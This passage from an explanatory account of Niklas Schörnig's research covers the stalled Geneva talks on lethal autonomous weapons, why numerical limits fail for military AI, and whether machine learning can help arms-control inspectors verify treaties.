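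Schörnig and Alwardt acknowledged a drawback to their approach of arguing from security. It requires taking military needs seriously, which may mean settling for restrictions when a ban is out of reach. In 2018 Schörnig had called for redoubled efforts to negotiate a ban. In 2021 he and Alwardt still considered one desirable but thought it might be unfeasible for the time being.

Better arguments probably would not have rescued the talks either. *AI for the Armed Forces Does not Need a Special Morality!*, an article in a German journal of military ethics, attributes the deadlock mainly to geopolitical rivalry. Rivals did agree on arms control during the Cold War, but both knew they could destroy each other. A government that expects to win the race in military AI has less reason to stop.

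The legal and security cases have since become harder to separate. Human Rights Watch, which did most to build the original campaign, argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that AI-planned attacks can be so fast and numerous that meaningful precautions for civilians become impossible. It adds that a force that chooses to hurry cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This is Schörnig's concern about speed expressed as a legal duty.

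### The American and Russian replies

The United States has argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons might improve compliance with the laws of war. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of this argument. He said that a robot feels no stress or desire for revenge, and that engineers could program it to hold fire when an attack would be unlawful. Critics used to answer that no machine could make the necessary judgements, but that is a risky basis for a permanent ban because the technology keeps improving. Schörnig's 2014 reply applies however capable machines become. Even if a careful programmer could build a lawful weapon, a government afraid of falling behind may not wait for one. The American argument therefore needs an assurance that states will test their weapons properly and keep the safeguards switched on in wartime.

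Schörnig reported in 2018 that Russia considered a ban premature because too much about the technology was uncertain. This is a familiar obstacle for preventive arms control, which tries to limit a weapon before anyone has it. Harald Müller had observed in 1996 that military planners will not give up a technology until they can fully assess its potential. By then, some of them have come to rely on it. Blinding lasers are one of the few weapons that states banned in advance, and they had little military value. Russia's argument has weakened because, according to Reinhold, Russian forces are now experimenting with AI to improve target selection in Shahed drones.

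### Meaningful human control

Many states and organisations hoped to avoid the dispute over definitions by requiring meaningful human control, which means that people keep real judgement over the use of force. Sauer argued in *Stepping back from the brink* that a binding obligation of this kind was hard to achieve but necessary and feasible.

Alwardt and Schörnig were less confident, because negotiators who no longer had to define "autonomy" would have to define "meaningful" instead. They cited the work of Merel Ekelhof, who showed that a fighter pilot on an ordinary bombing mission typically does not confirm the target by eye and relies on what others have found and checked. Either meaningful control is a low standard that this practice meets, or armed forces already violate it.

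They proposed making slower decisions the aim, with human control as a welcome result. Their most unusual argument concerned soldiers who use drugs or implants to think faster. Such soldiers might satisfy a rule about human control while making a crisis just as unstable. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that human control does not guarantee slower decisions.

Sauer answered that no single standard of human control fits every weapon, and the course he wrote with Schörnig adopts this view. A ship's gun may fire at missiles on its own within limits people set beforehand, but an attack that could endanger people requires far more human judgement. Engineers have to design for human control before the weapon reaches a soldier. The course presents such control as necessary without the reservations of 2021, though it is a joint text and may reflect Sauer's view more than Schörnig's.

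### What governments put in their strategies

In 2024 Schörnig, Abdullah Kasim Korkusuz, Thomas Reinhold and Liska Suckau examined which technologies governments considered important. Their study, *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies*, appeared in the CNTR Monitor, the research network's yearbook. It covers 19 documents from 12 countries, published between 2016 and 2023. The team sorted the technologies mentioned in these documents into 18 categories with 159 subcategories.

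All 12 countries mentioned computing, the category that includes AI, but they were vague about what they wanted AI to do. All except Belgium, Germany and Russia mentioned autonomous or automated technology. South Korea referred to 17 of the 18 categories and Germany to five.

These counts are a poor guide to what armed forces are building. Russia's strategy does not mention autonomy, and the two American ones do not mention uncrewed systems, although the United States had been flying armed drones for two decades. National security strategies are broad political documents that also cover subjects such as energy and pandemics, and military plans usually appear elsewhere. The sample also leaves out China, because the team needed documents in English or another language it could code. Reinhold later cited the study, calling its sources "doctrines", as evidence that military practice had partly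 overtaken theory. His examples from Ukraine support that claim much better than these counts do.

The theme of the next yearbook, published in November 2025, was AI. In the announcement, PRIF (2025) warned that AI could be destabilising because it accelerates combat, and said the volume would concentrate on systems already in use or close to it. Schörnig is one of the yearbook's 16 authors, but the announcement does not show who wrote each chapter. PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025*, a notice from Christian Reuter's research group in Darmstadt, attributes only one chapter, on the innovation race, to Reuter and Stefka Schmid. The yearbook's analysis of warfare at machine speed closely fits Schörnig's argument, but it is safer to credit it to the 16 authors as a group than to him.

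### The talks in Geneva

At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, five states called for an immediate ban. No state openly defended the weapons, though Israel, the Czech Republic and the United States suggested that autonomy could have benefits. A formal group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. In 2019 the states adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles were not binding, and critics found them vague.

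In his 2018 paper, Schörnig urged states to resolve the debate and to invite people from the technology industry who had spoken out against LAWS. His hopes for the industry now look optimistic. The 2024 study still cited Google employees' refusal to work on Maven, a Pentagon AI project, but it also noted that civilian technology firms had begun designing products for the war in Ukraine. A company that sells military software can still oppose weapons that choose human targets, but its advice is no longer disinterested.

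The states made more progress on substance. By late 2025, according to Schörnig and Sauer, many favoured prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can adequately control, and regulating the others. On 10 November 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Waffen* reported that the drone war in Ukraine had overtaken the debate, but that the coming meeting in Geneva offered a new chance.

Eight years after Schörnig called for a ban, the talks had produced no binding rules. Schörnig and Sauer attributed this mostly to the military importance governments attach to autonomy. Many states thought they could do without landmines and cluster munitions, or partly replace them with other weapons, but they expect autonomy to change warfare as much as the combustion engine did.

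The course only partly supports the strategy that he and Alwardt recommended. According to the course, many countries now see the risk of a flash war as the strongest reason to regulate, so the security argument has clearly become more widely accepted. But that argument was meant to persuade the major military powers in particular, and getting the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to agree is still listed in the course as one of the main obstacles. Because the CCW works by consensus, any of the five can block a treaty there.

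## Arms control for new technologies, 2019–2026

Even if the governments in Geneva agreed to limit autonomous weapons, it would still be unclear what an inspector should look for. In *Unmanned Systems* (2019), a chapter in Christian Reuter's volume *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, Schörnig presented the "robotic revolution" as a challenge for arms control. He and Frank Sauer explain the inspection problem in their unit of the EU's online course.

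### Why counting fails

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, is an example of the older method. It limited each bloc to 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. Governments exchanged lists of where their tanks were, and inspectors visited bases at short notice to check the lists. This worked because tanks are large, slow to build and useless to civilians. To gain a real advantage by cheating, a government would have had to hide hundreds of them.

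A treaty limiting drones that choose their own targets would be hard to verify. Two drones may be identical except for software that allows one of them to fire without approval. To find the difference, an inspector would have to examine the code, which no armed force wants to show a rival. Even full access might not be enough, because the behaviour of a modern AI system depends on millions or billions of numbers that the computer adjusts during training, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the system will do in a new situation. The owner could also install different software an hour after the inspector leaves.

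Schörnig and Sauer extend the point to military AI in general. AI is a function that software performs, so there is no object to count, and it is easy to copy. It is dual use, and its civilian developers would resist limits on their products. It also enables other systems rather than being a weapon itself, so the same image-recognition model can be harmless in a supply depot and dangerous in a missile.

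Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which is rare and hard to produce, so they are easier to control in this respect than autonomous weapons, which need no comparable material. Schörnig and Sauer expect that armed forces or terrorists may soon 3D-print the hardware when they need it and run it on stolen software, so there would be no factory to inspect.

The argument that numerical limits fail is strongest for software and can easily be taken too far. PRIF's description of the research group that Schörnig co-heads calls such limits difficult or virtually impossible for all the technologies the group studies, including hypersonic missiles. But Russia showed its hypersonic glider Avangard to American inspectors in 2019, and the New START treaty counted the long-range missiles that carry it. Schörnig and Sauer more carefully write that counting fails "in most cases".

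### Rules for uses

Their alternative is qualitative arms control, which restricts how armed forces use a technology rather than how many machines they have. For autonomous weapons, the rules would specify whether a human or a machine decides to attack, when, and under what circumstances. A treaty might let a drone strike radar stations on its own inside a marked area for two hours, but require an officer's decision for any attack that could endanger people. The rule would still make sense after engineers replaced the drone and its software.

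Schörnig and Sauer remark that nobody has yet rethought arms control for these technologies, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers an older model. It bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for use as a weapon. The treaty also covers poisons invented after states negotiated it. PRIF counts the organisation that monitors the convention among the few parts of arms control that still function, so a rule about uses can work for a dual-use technology.

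Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on chemical weapons. Chemical weapons leave residues that a laboratory can identify, but the wreckage of a drone that attacked on its own looks much like that of a drone with an operator. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces record how a human controlled each attack and deposit a digital fingerprint of the record, which would reveal any later change. Inspectors could then ask for the record of a suspicious attack. However, a government could still leave the most embarrassing attacks unrecorded.

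Governments have so far preferred rules without verification. In early 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by February 2025. Schörnig and Sauer describe it as one of the most important initiatives in the field. Its ten measures include training users to understand a system's limits, giving each system explicit and well-defined uses, and keeping the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. These measures are a form of qualitative arms control, but the declaration is not binding, and neither Russia nor China had joined.

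Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also begin with the features that make AI hard to control, then propose concrete steps that governments could take now to give later agreements a better chance. Preparing early is sensible when no treaty is in sight, because methods of verifying compliance take years to develop and negotiators will need them when political conditions improve.

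### The book with Thomas Reinhold

Schörnig, a political scientist, has worked on questions about code mainly with Thomas Reinhold, a computer scientist who was then at the Technical University of Darmstadt and later moved to PRIF. According to the Portobello Bookshop's *Thomas Reinhold*, he studies the militarisation of cyberspace and the influence of AI on military developments, especially where they affect disarmament.

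The two edited *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*, which Springer published in October 2022. Its 15 chapters are meant for readers without a background in computing. After an introduction to AI and arms control, the book covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, nuclear testing, conventional forces and cyber weapons, and ends with chapters that compare these fields. Machine learning is described as "Janus-faced" in the subtitle because the same methods may both destabilise a crisis and help inspectors.

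In 1987 Allan Din edited a volume for SIPRI, *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, which warned of control failures and accidental war but also included a chapter on using computers in verification. Schörnig and Reinhold revisit Din's volume in their introduction and ask what has changed in the 35 years since. One change is the increase in computing power. An advanced Intel processor had 275,000 transistors in 1985, and processors in 2022 had more than three billion.

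A bigger change for arms control is the kind of AI in use. In Din's day the typical program was an expert system, which follows rules that people have written and always gives the same answer to the same input, so a patient specialist could trace how it reached a conclusion. Machine learning finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and often even its makers cannot say which pattern produced a particular result. AI has thus become far more useful to inspectors, but harder for them to explain to a government they accuse.

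Besides giving technical advice, Reinhold wrote the closing chapter, on arms control for AI itself, and co-wrote the one on cyber weapons with Reuter. Reinhold and Reuter (2022) treat AI and cyber weapons as "natural siblings" and note that states had not agreed on what threat cyber weapons pose, let alone on a binding treaty. This is a discouraging precedent for military AI, which also consists of code that a state can copy and hide.

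### AI as an aid to inspectors

In his own chapter, Schörnig (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Arms Control Tool*, turned to the more hopeful side of Din's argument. The online course cites the chapter for the use of AI on satellite images, openly available photographs and seismic signals. For trade data and landmines, it refers to a 2019 PRIF report by Nico Lück. The applications have in common that people must find something rare in a mass of ordinary material:

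- Trade data: a secret nuclear programme needs vacuum pumps, special steel and precision machine tools, and each purchase may look innocent. A program can search customs records for suspicious combinations of buyers and goods.
- Satellite images: software compares pictures of the same place over time and marks changes, such as new buildings at a military base. Photographs from open sources can help to show whether a facility is in operation.
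- Seismic signals: an underground explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. The waves differ, and a model can learn to pick out the unnatural events.
- Landmines: ground-penetrating radar detects stones and roots as well as mines, and AI can help to tell them apart.

Schörnig and Sauer also mention translation software for inspectors who have many documents to read, and small robots that take samples in flooded or contaminated places. They argue that faster and more accurate checking would make cheating less attractive, because a government would have to expect to be caught early.

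Other new technologies may make some of these methods less effective. According to the course, a state could use 3D printing to make parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with less risk of detection. Parts that a state prints domestically don't appear in customs records, so analysts would have to look for the printers and metal powders instead.

As evidence that practitioners are interested, the course cites an internal poll by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. In the poll, 86 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that AI and machine learning could help with safeguards surveillance. Software is well suited to this task because the agency's cameras in nuclear plants produce enormous numbers of pictures in which almost nothing happens. The poll is weaker evidence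 than the percentage suggests, because it comes from a 2020 report, the course does not state how many people answered, and the question concerned only the prospects for one task. Schörnig and Sauer add that many pilot projects have shown significant benefits, but they cite no performance figures.

### Whether states would accept the results

If the evidence that a government broke a treaty is a photograph flagged by a model, the government can reply that the model is wrong or that its makers trained it on biased data. Schörnig and Sauer therefore leave open whether states would accept an opaque algorithm's analysis.

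They also list four weaknesses of machine learning that the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described in 2018. It needs a lot of data, is brittle when a task differs from its training, is opaque, and does not understand what it has learned. Models have improved greatly since then, and the first two problems are less severe for everyday tasks. Arms control is harder because violations are rare. Between 1999 and 2017 there were only six declared nuclear tests, all by North Korea, so a model has few recent examples to learn from.

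The rarity of violations causes another difficulty. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 satellite images a week, ten of which show forbidden construction. If its software finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one per cent of the harmless images, analysts will have about 109 flagged images to check, of which about 100 are false alarms. The software saves them nearly all the work, but an accusation based on the flag alone would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

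This supports the view, shared by Schörnig, Sauer and most commentators, that AI should assist human officials and not replace them. The model supplies a lead, and people then examine the image, ask for an explanation or request an inspection. The decisive evidence would come from the inspection, which provides samples and photographs that the accused government can examine.

This division of labour has a weakness, because Schörnig's 2014 point about drone operators who depend on a software filter also applies to an analyst at the IAEA. The analyst never sees the one building that the software missed in the example. The problem is more manageable in verification than in combat, since the analyst has more time than a ship's crew under missile attack and an agency can have people check a random sample of the rejected images.

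Schörnig and Sauer also suggest that AI could make arms control more objective and reduce human error and bias. Human assessments have been wrong before. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs of what he described as Iraqi chemical-weapons bunkers, but American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. Careful algorithmic analysis might have produced a more cautious interpretation of the photographs, but it could not have made a government that wanted a war present the doubts.

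They conclude that technology can improve arms control significantly but probably will not revolutionise it, since it is unlikely to make up for missing trust between states. The claim about trust is too strong as a general rule. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, yet they destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. They needed inspectors because neither would take the other's word. Both sides trusted the method, because it is hard to dispute that a missile has been destroyed when workers cut it in half in front of witnesses. The more serious objection to an opaque model is that it doesn't provide evidence that is this hard to dispute.

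The end of the same treaty supports Schörnig and Sauer's argument. The United States withdrew in 2019 because it believed a new Russian cruise missile exceeded the permitted range, which Russia denied. Russia also maintained that the treaty covered long-range armed drones, and the United States disagreed. Better image analysis might have added evidence about the missile, but software could not have resolved the dispute over what the treaty meant or made Russia comply.

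Governments also have reason to hesitate because software that helps inspectors find missile launchers can also help bombers target them. A state with a small nuclear force may depend on hiding its launchers, and it will be reluctant to help train a system that makes hiding them impossible. Negotiators would have to agree on who may see the software's results and how precise they may be, much as older treaties limited where inspectors could go and what they could photograph.

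### The course and the research network

*Arms control and EDT*, from EUNPDC eLearning, shows that Schörnig and Sauer kept their assessment of AI and trust when they revised the unit in 2026. Schörnig edits the whole course, which covers the EU's non-proliferation and disarmament agenda. His unit with Sauer deals with drones, AI, quantum computing, nanotechnology and the enhancement of soldiers. The last two have attracted almost no diplomatic attention, partly because politicians still see many of their military uses as science fiction.

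Schörnig now does most of his research within CNTR, the network that PRIF founded in 2023 with the Technical University of Darmstadt and Justus Liebig University Giessen. PRIF's *Neue Technologien verstehen und Rüstungskontrolle stärken* (2023) says the network is meant to bring natural scientists and engineers into peace research, as Germany's science council had recommended. The group that Schörnig leads with Reuter studies how dangerous new military technologies may become, how inspectors can check limits on them, and how new technology can make those checks more reliable. His earlier work on drones and autonomy mostly concerned the dangers, so the questions about inspection are a change of emphasis.

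The network made verification the theme of its 2026 yearbook, presented on 5 November. According to CNTR's *Virtual Book Launch* (2026), few treaties with formal verification remain, so the volume examines opportunities for verification both with and without treaties. For example, a government or research institute can buy commercial satellite images of a suspected missile site without anyone's permission. This could preserve verification skills while negotiations are frozen, but without a treaty, outsiders have no right to inspect the inside of buildings, which satellite images don't show.

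In its announcement, PRIF reports that AI can make it simpler to select and analyse data if developers make it trustworthy. PRIF expects quantum sensors, which exploit the behaviour of single particles, to let inspectors take measurements that used to be difficult or much more expensive. Genetic analysis may help trace the origin of a biological threat. The network wants Germany to support such methods in negotiations and to fund the step from basic research to practical use. The announcement quotes Malte Göttsche, a co-editor, and credits none of the findings to Schörnig. Other institutes are doing similar work, and SIPRI held an expert meeting on quantum technologies in nuclear verification in late November (SIPRI 2026).

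PRIF had also hosted a workshop on the subject in the summer, with money from an EU-funded network of peace researchers. An article on the discussions appeared on PRIF Blog on 27 November 2026 and is best read as the institute's view, not Schörnig's own. According to the article, public debate is fixated on the dangers of new military technology and neglects what the same technology could do for arms control. Keeping up has also become harder, according to the article, because drone makers now release improvements within weeks instead of years. A treaty that lists technical features would be out of date before parliaments had ratified it, which is another argument for rules about uses.

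According to the article, export controls are the only kind of arms control that still interests governments internationally, because they fear what rivals might do with new technologies. Verification depends instead on a government's willingness to let rivals look at its own forces. The workshop's verification projects were still at an early stage, and the article does not describe them individually. The Foreign Office's funding for CNTR was originally due to run until the end of 2026, but PRIF now gives 2027 as the final year.
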